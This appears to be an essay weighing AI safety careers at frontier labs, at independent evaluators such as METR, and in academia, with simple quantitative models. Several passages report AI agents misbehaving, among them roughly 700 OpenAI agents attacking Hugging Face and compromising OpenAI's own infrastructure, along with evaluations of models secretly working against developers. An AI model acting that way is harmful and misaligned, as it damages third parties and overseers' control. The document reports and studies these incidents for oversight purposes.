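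He had hoped for this kind of opportunity to study a dangerous model and argue about its release beforehand. Anthropic did delay Mythos, though that doesn't prove his note was the reason. In June the company sent him to Washington after the government barred foreigners from using two newer models. He was part of a team that argued for releasing one of them, Fable 5, which had extra safeguards. The two positions are consistent if the safeguards work, but his work in Washington shows how a company can use a respected researcher's credibility for a purpose that also suits its business. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he stayed beyond the year.

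### Joe Carlsmith's doubts about the company he joined

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains in unusual detail how someone can take such a job while fearing what the company might do.

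One objection to the job is that most of the risk from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. What the document says might also affect how well training makes a model obey it, and might matter for other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. He considered himself especially well placed to help. Even if the job didn't work out, he expected to learn a lot about frontier AI development, which he had been writing about from a distance.

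He has severe doubts about Anthropic. He thinks the technology it and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that a wiser, better coordinated world would not let any company try to build it yet.

He still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like. He believes it is unusually likely to do safety research on frontier models, share evidence of danger and push for good regulation. He weighs this against its contribution to the race between companies. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but notes that this comparison should also account for what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost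 to its business.

Carlsmith doesn't think the decision has to depend on whether the company is good overall. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so she should expect a job at a harmful company to do harm. But her own work may also prevent harm. Suppose that joining helps the company compete, which does 1 unit of harm, and that her safety research prevents 3 units. She does 2 units of good, even if the company as a whole does harm. If the research prevented only half a unit, she shouldn't join. Someone might also believe that it is wrong to take part in such a project even if joining does more good than harm. On that question, Carlsmith relies largely on his intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to work where they do.

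He considers whether people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies. He supports restraint, but argues that a pause mainly gives safety researchers more time, and somebody has to do that research. He adds that companies can also help bring about restraint by revealing evidence of danger. He grants that the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic is a concern and that he is adding to it. To protect his public writing, he agreed in advance that Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but that he can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would see being unable to do the public writing he wants as a strong reason to leave, though he thinks that if he does leave, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

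One commenter said the essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty to rein in all the companies. Another replied that the first commenter and Carlsmith simply disagreed about the strength of the arguments. Still, the treaty suggestion exposes a gap in the essay, because Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about what he could achieve in another job but chooses not to explain his thinking on that. He makes a good case that a safety job can be worthwhile despite grave doubts about the employer, but he doesn't show that it is better than a job at a nonprofit or a university.

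Carlsmith's work reached a product quickly. Anthropic published the new constitution on 21 January 2026, about two months after he started. VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) names Amanda Askell as its main author and Carlsmith as one of four other contributors. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz gives Carlsmith a larger role and quotes Anthropic's statement that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Carlsmith was still at the company in March 2026, when he gave the lecture published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*.

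An outsider would struggle to get ideas into a major model's training so fast. It is harder to know whether the constitution makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic has since published examples of Claude taking unintended actions in evaluations and internal use, so the objection about models that don't do as they are told still applies.

Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours are also less independent of each other, and of Anthropic, than they may appear. Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith's former employer, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving's cofounder Holden Karnofsky contributed to the constitution and, as 80,000 Hours discloses, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours's agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between unconnected sources, though these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

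### The jobs to which the argument applies

The arguments so far apply to people whose job is to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours recommends four groups of company jobs: technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, work on policies for releasing systems safely, and information security, which includes preventing model theft. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall.

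80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards transformative AI. These jobs include research to make models more powerful, as well as marketing, sales, fundraising, design, personnel and most operations work. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about it being a force for good. It guesses that securing powerful systems is useful at any company, however irresponsible, whereas the value of communications work depends on how good the company is.

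A job's effect on safety can differ from what its title suggests. An operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company might do a lot of good, while an alignment researcher might make models more useful and so speed up their development. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other jobs during the hiring process. Someone who takes one of those other jobs needs a different reason for joining than the safety role they applied for.

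One argument is that so many people work on AI capabilities that one more makes little difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one extra person would add only 1/6,000 to the total. The adviser thought what this person learned could help AI safety much more than their work would add to capabilities. But the conference covers all of machine learning, and far fewer people train frontier models, so a skilled recruit to one of those teams would probably add a larger share.

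80,000 Hours isn't convinced by people who defend taking a harmful job on the grounds that the company would otherwise just hire someone else. The company presumably chose the candidate because it expected her to do the work better than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is short of talent.

### Whether pay and colleagues change people's judgement

80,000 Hours takes seriously the danger that a researcher who joins with good intentions will gradually lose the ability to tell whether her work is helping. Pay is high and often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. Colleagues tend to believe in the company, partly because people who don't are less likely to work there. Someone who arrives thinking the company underestimates AI risk may slowly adopt its view for social reasons.

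Carlsmith accepts that he is open to such influence. He points out that he had published many of his core views before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who hold different ones. But he won't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might persuade him with good arguments. He intends to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if Anthropic's shares lost their value.

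The shares drew a sharper objection from one critic, who argued that somebody who assesses Claude's constitution should not stand to lose huge sums if he decides that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for the time being because he valued the donations they would make possible and the security they would give him and his family. He said he might give them up later.

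Another Anthropic employee replied that he did not notice the value of his shares affecting him when he argued internally for commercially costly steps. He thought his social surroundings and his secure, high-status job biased him much more. A reader answered, plausibly, that people are often unaware of what influences them. Employees who plan to donate the money still have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to want the company to prosper. This conflict may matter more now that Anthropic has filed to go public, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192*, because a listing would make it easier for staff to value and sell their shares.

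Some employees do leave. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few weeks later and blamed the industry's safety culture, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. These cases show that pay and colleagues don't sway everyone's judgement. They don't show how often this happens, because resignations make the news, while a person who stays after her judgement has shifted may not notice it herself. Staff such as Hubinger still speak publicly about extinction, but that doesn't rule out such a shift, because someone can keep a high estimate of the risk and still become too forgiving of her own employer.

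80,000 Hours suggests that employees keep friends and savings outside the company and regularly ask themselves whether they could still leave. It thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to money and social pressure, but a newcomer may not know whether she is one of them. Before she starts, she could write down what would make her resign and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI, who could then tell her if her standards have slipped.

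## The case for independent organisations and against joining companies

Because METR refuses company money, its researchers' salaries don't depend on whether a company releases a model. People who favour independent safety organisations think this independence can matter more than a company's resources. Some also say safety researchers should refuse company jobs because the work does more harm than good.

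### What independence makes possible

An independent organisation can ask questions that a company has little reason to pay for, such as whether the company's safety arguments are sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems doing AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Anthropic's staff may have made the same criticisms internally, but the company would have decided whether to publish them.

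An independent organisation can also compare competing companies. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies. A researcher at one of those companies could hardly have compiled such a report, because rival companies would not show her their unreleased models.

Independence also makes a favourable verdict more informative. Suppose readers think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't. A favourable company report should then raise readers' estimate that it is safe from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If an outside evaluator would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, her approval should raise the estimate to 75%. But if the company could hide the worst evidence from her,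 so that she approved 60% of unsafe models, the estimate should rise only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people arguing about outside evaluators so often end up arguing about how much access evaluators have.

### The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, alongside a separate report by OpenAI.

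OpenAI first offered the investigators two days at its San Francisco headquarters, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in its offices, and stayed until ten at night, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. Greenblatt (2026) says in his post introducing the investigators' report that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models they used for the analysis. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

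The public learned from the outside investigators that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, not just one or two as previously believed, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. The investigators also described how the agents organised themselves and why they said they joined in. OpenAI's own report covered a longer period in less depth and drew partly on the investigators' findings. OpenAI could have published all of this itself, but readers would have had more reason to wonder what it had left out.

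The outsiders' report also had large gaps, which they disclosed. OpenAI limited them to the week of 7–13 July, although the agents had misused its systems since May and continued to compromise them after that week. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the part his colleague was allowed to study.

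The investigators were also short of time. Cotra said they understood some big things, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day. There was too much material to read, so they used AI models to analyse it, and Wijk found these models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. A larger team could have read more of the transcripts itself, but it still could not have answered the questions that OpenAI had excluded. An OpenAI employee might have been able to study those questions for months, but would have needed the company's permission to publish.

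### The argument that company safety work does harm

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a forum post that seems to date from early 2024, Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons for safety researchers to stay away from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

His first reason is that safety methods can't keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. He also thinks safety research makes AI more powerful. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and a study of a dangerous capability may give people who hear about it ideas for building one.

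Ellen's third reason is competitive pressure. Managers can order a safety researcher to do work she did not join the company to do, and her judgement may suffer after long hours among people paid by the same company. Ellen's only example of reassignment is a rumour, which he had heard third-hand and could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on Gemini. Finally, he thinks companies use safety research to look responsible when they recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, a practice critics call safety-washing.

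Other opponents of company jobs accept that the companies have produced landmark safety research. But they object that the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful, and will use any safety result that helps with that. Even a test for dangerous abilities can become a score that engineers try to raise. Important results may also stay secret, because employees sign confidentiality agreements. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

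These opponents argue that a researcher gives up little by refusing to join a frontier AI company, because anyone good enough to get a job at one can probably already do good research elsewhere. They suggest working at METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or an organisation that works on policy.

### What the conclusion depends on

Safety work at a company could speed up AI and still be worth doing if it reduced risk by more than the extra time would have. The value of that time depends largely on whether people outside the companies would have used it to solve alignment.

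One critic of company jobs tried to put numbers on this. Suppose the companies have a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, and that nonprofits, given enough time, would have an 80% chance. If either success would be enough, and the two are independent, the overall chance of success is

p + (1 − p) × q,

where p is the companies' chance and q is the outsiders'. Here that gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. A researcher who joins a company raises p slightly, but she may also lower q by leaving outsiders less time. Joining does good overall if

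(1 − q) × rise in p > (1 − p) × fall in q.

If she raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points, a fall of only 0.0025 points in the outsiders' chance cancels the gain. The table shows how this threshold changes if outsiders are less likely to succeed.

| Outsiders' chance of success | Fall in that chance that cancels a 0.01-point gain at the companies |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 points |
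| 50% | 0.0063 points |
| 20% | 0.0100 points |
| 5% | 0.0119 points |

Someone who has high hopes for outside research should therefore tolerate only about a fifth as much acceleration as someone who has almost none.

Suppose that another year would add five points to the outsiders' chance. Then about four hours would add 0.0025 points. If 5,000 people are building advanced AI and it is five years away, one more average worker brings it forward by about nine hours, which is too much. A safety researcher with a tenth of that effect brings it forward by less than an hour, so she should join, provided she can add 0.01 points.

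Opponents of joining companies say that no company has a workable plan for aligning superintelligence, and that an extra researcher won't change this. A defender of company jobs replied that moving the odds from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person, and that the case against joining rests on very pessimistic assumptions that most people worried about AI don't share.

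The two sides also tend to disagree about what kind of alignment research will work. Companies have the models and the computing power, which is an obvious advantage if the solution looks like ordinary work on large neural networks, but worth much less if those methods will fail on superintelligence. The case for working outside companies also assumes that they would adopt an outsider's solution. Opponents of joining companies think a company's ordinary engineers could apply a good published method even if it employed no alignment researchers. That seems plausible for a finished method, but less so for one that needs repeated testing on each new model.

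### Replies about acceleration and replaceability

80,000 Hours calls the argument about acceleration "very powerful", but doesn't consider it decisive in every case. It thinks safety jobs speed up AI less than most company jobs do, and that some may even slow it down. It accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, though it says people disagree strongly about which research does.

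It also distinguishes between kinds of capabilities work. In 2024 it thought that training larger models sped up progress most, and that work after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, mattered less. This may no longer hold, because companies now do very large reinforcement learning runs after the initial training.

Another reply is that delay could be dangerous. If the world keeps making more chips while AI research slows down, progress could be very sudden once the research catches up, which would leave less time to study models that are advanced but not yet dangerous. Ellen objects that growth in the supply of chips depends on the AI companies, which were buying more than Nvidia could supply. A general slowdown in AI would probably reduce spending on chips, although one person's refusal to take a job would not.

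80,000 Hours also suggests that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by moving faster than careless ones. Ellen points out that staff at all three leading companies can tell themselves that theirs is the responsible one and their rivals are careless. They can't all be right, so an applicant needs evidence about the company she is considering before relying on this argument.

People also defend company jobs by saying that someone else would do the work anyway, but a runner-up who would have done nearly as much harm might have done nearly as much good too. An applicant therefore can't discount the harm without also discounting the benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

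A commenter on Ellen's post defended joining by arguing that if safety-minded people refuse, the company will hire replacements who are less skilled and less concerned about safety. It will still advertise its safety work almost as effectively, and its staff as a whole will care less about the danger. The commenter would even take a capabilities job for this reason, but thought that getting funding for safety research elsewhere was probably better still. The argument therefore gives little reason to choose Anthropic over METR.

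Ellen thinks it is a mistake to consider only one person's decision. He argues that if advisers stopped recommending these jobs, a community might recognise that the companies were doing harm and start trying to restrain them. The companies would also have more trouble replacing people who turned them down, because many of the runners-up would refuse too. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours advertised company jobs in areas such as IT support and product engineering, and 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had flagged. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours review, replied that a company job, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some readers.

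80,000 Hours based its review partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The first was about whether people should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities, and the other two were follow-ups. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people responded or how many gave each answer. It says only that many of the considerations remain highly debated, and Hilton described the published answers to the first survey as a range of opinions. The adviser who pointed to the 6,000 authors at NeurIPS was one respondent, while other people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against company jobs because of colleagues' influence. The surveys are therefore evidence that informed people disagree, but not of which view is more common.

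### The weaknesses of independent work

An evaluator who criticises a company may need its help again a few months later. The report on the Hugging Face attack acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that such a relationship doesn't rule out public criticism. But it is harder to know what evaluators omit or soften to keep their access.

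Funding is another difficulty for independent organisations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who would pay evaluators and saying they needed a viable business model. Accepting company money makes an organisation less credible, but one that refuses it has to rely on a small number of foundations and donors, and may have to drop a project if one of them loses interest.

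Small organisations may also struggle to train newcomers. The chief scientists of METR and Redwood Research spent their days at OpenAI going through the agents' records themselves, and each such investigation leaves senior people less time to supervise juniors. Opponents of company jobs say the companies offer little direct mentorship either, so a newcomer should compare the particular teams that have offered her a place.

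Even honest independent evaluators can be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, added that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Company evaluators have the same problem, but outsiders usually have less time and information to overcome it.

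### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. If the arrangement works, a person could have much of that access without joining the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

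Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

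Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks much more independent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

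Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators to learn from them.

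On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table lists their tasks, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and limits reported mainly in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Limits |
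|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
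| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

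He welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

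It is too early to judge the results. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027. But the agreements already make access to internal models a weaker reason to join Anthropic instead of METR, at least for someone who could become one of METR's six people at Anthropic. OpenAI employees can still see and discuss much that an embedded assessor can't.

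## The case for academia, and how much time it needs

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six inside OpenAI. Such arrangements can't grow much unless somebody trains more researchers, and people who recommend academia think universities are the best place to train them. They also think professors can speak more freely than company employees and are taken more seriously by other scientists.

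Most of these benefits arrive late. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* puts a PhD at six years and the wait for tenure, or permanent job security, at another six to eight. A student who starts in 2027 on that schedule would get tenure in about 2040. The value of an academic career may therefore depend on how soon AI can transform society or do most research by itself.

### David Krueger's argument

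David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge in 2021 and explained his choice in *AI x-risk reduction*. His main reason was mentorship. He made a quick estimate that an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry.

The figure of 10 is plausible for an established group. Krueger later learned that Cambridge would normally let him supervise at most eight PhD students at once. If the group is full and each student takes four years, two finish every year, or 10 in five years. A new professor would produce fewer at first, because the group takes time to fill and nobody finishes until about the fourth year.

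Krueger also expected faster exponential growth, since students go on to train others. But few students can become professors. If all 10 go to companies and train three people each, they add 30 researchers in the next five years, while the industry researcher's three trainees add nine. The professor's advantage then stays at about three to one across generations.

Some of these students would have become safety researchers without him. If two-thirds would have found another supervisor in the field, he has added only about three people in five years. The industry figure should be reduced for the same reason, but nobody seems to have measured by how much in either case.

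His other general argument was that academia is a better base for advocacy. He thought a post at a top university had more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics saw employees of big technology companies as sell-outs to some extent. He believed reducing the risk would probably take both radical changes in governance and political activism alongside the industry's critics. A company is unlikely to support staff who campaign against its main business.

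Krueger's other reasons were about personal fit. He doesn't much like coding, has more ideas than he can pursue alone, and wanted to spend his time managing, writing and giving talks without a boss. He accepted that someone with a clear research agenda, and good reason to think it wouldn't advance without her, had a strong case for concentrating on her own research.

The fullest reply appears to be by Rohin Shah, since it includes a summary planned for his Alignment Newsletter. Like Krueger, he was defending a choice he had already made. He expected the field to grow more through good research, which opens up problems for others to work on, than through direct mentoring, which students could get from an ordinary PhD programme anyway. He also believed that he would do better and faster research in industry, that early research matters more than later research, and that an industry salary would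 let him donate much more. He found the argument about advocacy the most persuasive part of Krueger's case, although he was unsure whether radical political change was necessary.

Another reader pointed out that tenure-track jobs at the top 20 universities are very hard to get. Someone answered that a candidate who fails can still become a research scientist at a company, after losing perhaps two years. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world, and said he would definitely have reconsidered academia if no university in the top 100 had wanted him. His argument is therefore about professors at strong universities, and most PhD students will never get such a job.

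### What Krueger has done since

After a year at Cambridge, Krueger said he was enjoying the job very much. Teaching took less time than he had expected, but marking and administration took more. Many newcomers had asked him why anyone would choose academia now. They worried that AI would arrive soon, that they would need access to the largest models, and that academic incentives would push them towards less relevant topics.

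He replied that universities still seemed the best place to train people quickly and give them credentials, and that this was probably worth more than direct research even if time was fairly short. Open models were available, and companies seemed keen to give academics access to theirs. But he had done less work with large models than he wanted. He also expected to spend only about $1 million a year as a professor, but thought people should be planning how to spend $10 million a year or more because funders had so much money.

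When David Krueger gave the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he was supervising seven PhD students and encouraging them to drive their own research. In 2023 he was also a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. He moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, before completing the five years at Cambridge that would have tested his estimate.

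Much of his recent work is political. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organise the public about AI risks, and Manifund's *David Krueger* describes him as both its chief executive and a professor. He argued on the podcast For Humanity that research alone would not be enough and that less than five years remained to change course. In September 2026 he went further and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on more powerful AI, in an interview with the Turkish agency Anadolu, *Yapay zeka uzmanından "yavaşlamanın" yetmeyeceği, ileri sistemlerin inşasının "durdurulması" gerektiği uyarısı*.

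A research scientist at OpenAI would probably lose their job for running such a campaign. Hubinger and others at Anthropic talk openly about extinction, but organising the public to stop their employer's main business would go much further. Krueger's career is good evidence that a university post leaves room for this kind of advocacy. It is weaker evidence that the post gives him his influence, because he set up a separate organisation to do the campaigning. He has also managed without much job security. *David Scott Krueger*, a profile from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he works, lists him as an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure.

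Yoshua Bengio, also at the University of Montreal, has far more standing. He says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He is the most cited computer scientist alive, and his reputation comes from decades of work on neural networks, so a new lecturer can't expect the same attention. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, for his own safety research. The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* reports that LawZero received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026, which is hundreds of times what Krueger expected to spend in a year at Cambridge.

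### Adam Gleave's case for a PhD

Krueger was choosing between jobs for people who already have a doctorate. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a March 2024 post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is for people earlier in their careers. It mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI. He argues that a PhD is usually the best way for someone to become a research lead with their own agenda, and that AI safety is short of such people.

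He reasons that testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced supervisor can often tell straight away whether it is promising. A student who brings a supervisor an idea every week therefore gets feedback about 25 times as often as one who has to finish a project first. The student also learns why the supervisor expects an idea to fail, and can compare the supervisor's judgement with that of other professors and postdocs. After a few years, the student will start to disagree with them for good reasons.

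A PhD also gives most students three to five years of fairly secure funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, the freedom to try two or more risky research agendas. Gleave thinks company leaders often set research agendas, so junior staff get little practice exploring their own ideas. Independent nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research often have set agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Independent researchers have complete freedom but usually no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

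Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD to everyone. He thinks someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer should join a great engineering team, and that engineering at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Many PhD students have mental health problems, often with little support. PhD students learn to predict whether a project will succeed, but not whether its success would make AI safer.

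One critic said that many PhD programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The critic argued that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD with a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but thought that even a mediocre programme teaches useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating experiments with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored.

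The critic also disputed a central argument for academia, a commenter's claim that universities were the only system that would produce good researchers at scale over the next few years. The critic offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers, and thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs do, and probably somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without a PhD. One OpenAI employee had no undergraduate degree and a background more in engineering than in research. They described getting mentoring from a manager, advice from colleagues and substantial time to explore new research directions, but warned that their case was unusual.

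Neither side had figures. Gleave did note that most research leads at the companies have PhDs, but that partly reflects how people entered the field years ago. The companies' safety teams now have more experienced researchers, who could train juniors if their managers give them time. Some academics who were willing to supervise safety students have left for industry.

### Academic incentives

*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts that academic safety research will lean towards near-term problems by default, because students and their supervisors want papers in established venues. A student may do better by solving a well-defined part of a problem in existing models than by spending three years on a question about future systems that she can't yet state precisely.

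Publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Most machine learning researchers avoid the wait by posting papers online before review. But writing the papers still takes time, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out that someone who expects an AI take-off within two years may not want to spend that time writing.

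Krueger thinks the pressure to publish is real but has eased as safety has become a respectable subject. He also thinks it does some good, because academic standards of rigour make it easier to tell whether a line of research is making progress, and other machine learning researchers will build on work that meets those standards. He had heard that personality and fashion have too much influence on which research people admire on the online forums where many safety researchers publish. Someone who agreed with him said that students often hear that they can't publish on a subject when they actually need to explain it better.

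Incentives also affect what company researchers study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Company researchers may therefore avoid publishable questions that would embarrass their employer. This matters most for someone studying a topic like how often commercial models deceive their users. Someone working on the foundations of agency has more reason to worry about academia, where researchers may avoid important questions that are hard to publish.

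Peer review may also make academic findings more credible to the public. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. The survey was about scientists in general, so it doesn't show that people would trust a professor over a scientist at Anthropic. Peer review in machine learning also has problems, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT.

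### When a PhD pays for itself

Krueger said the choice between academia and industry depends mainly on timelines. He thought a faculty post was clearly better than industry if AI was more than about 5 to 10 years away, and agreed that the threshold was closer to 10 to 15 years for someone starting a PhD. Gleave considers a PhD unattractive if transformative AI arrives within five years and much more attractive if it takes 10. But 80,000 Hours says the decision doesn't depend much on timelines.

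A simple calculation shows where they differ. Suppose that a student would produce one unit of useful research a year if she took a job now. During a five-year PhD she produces a fraction p of that, and afterwards she produces r units a year. If AI makes human research irrelevant after T years, where T is more than five, her total is

5p + r(T − 5)

with the PhD and T without it. The two are equal when

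T = 5(r − p) ÷ (r − 1).

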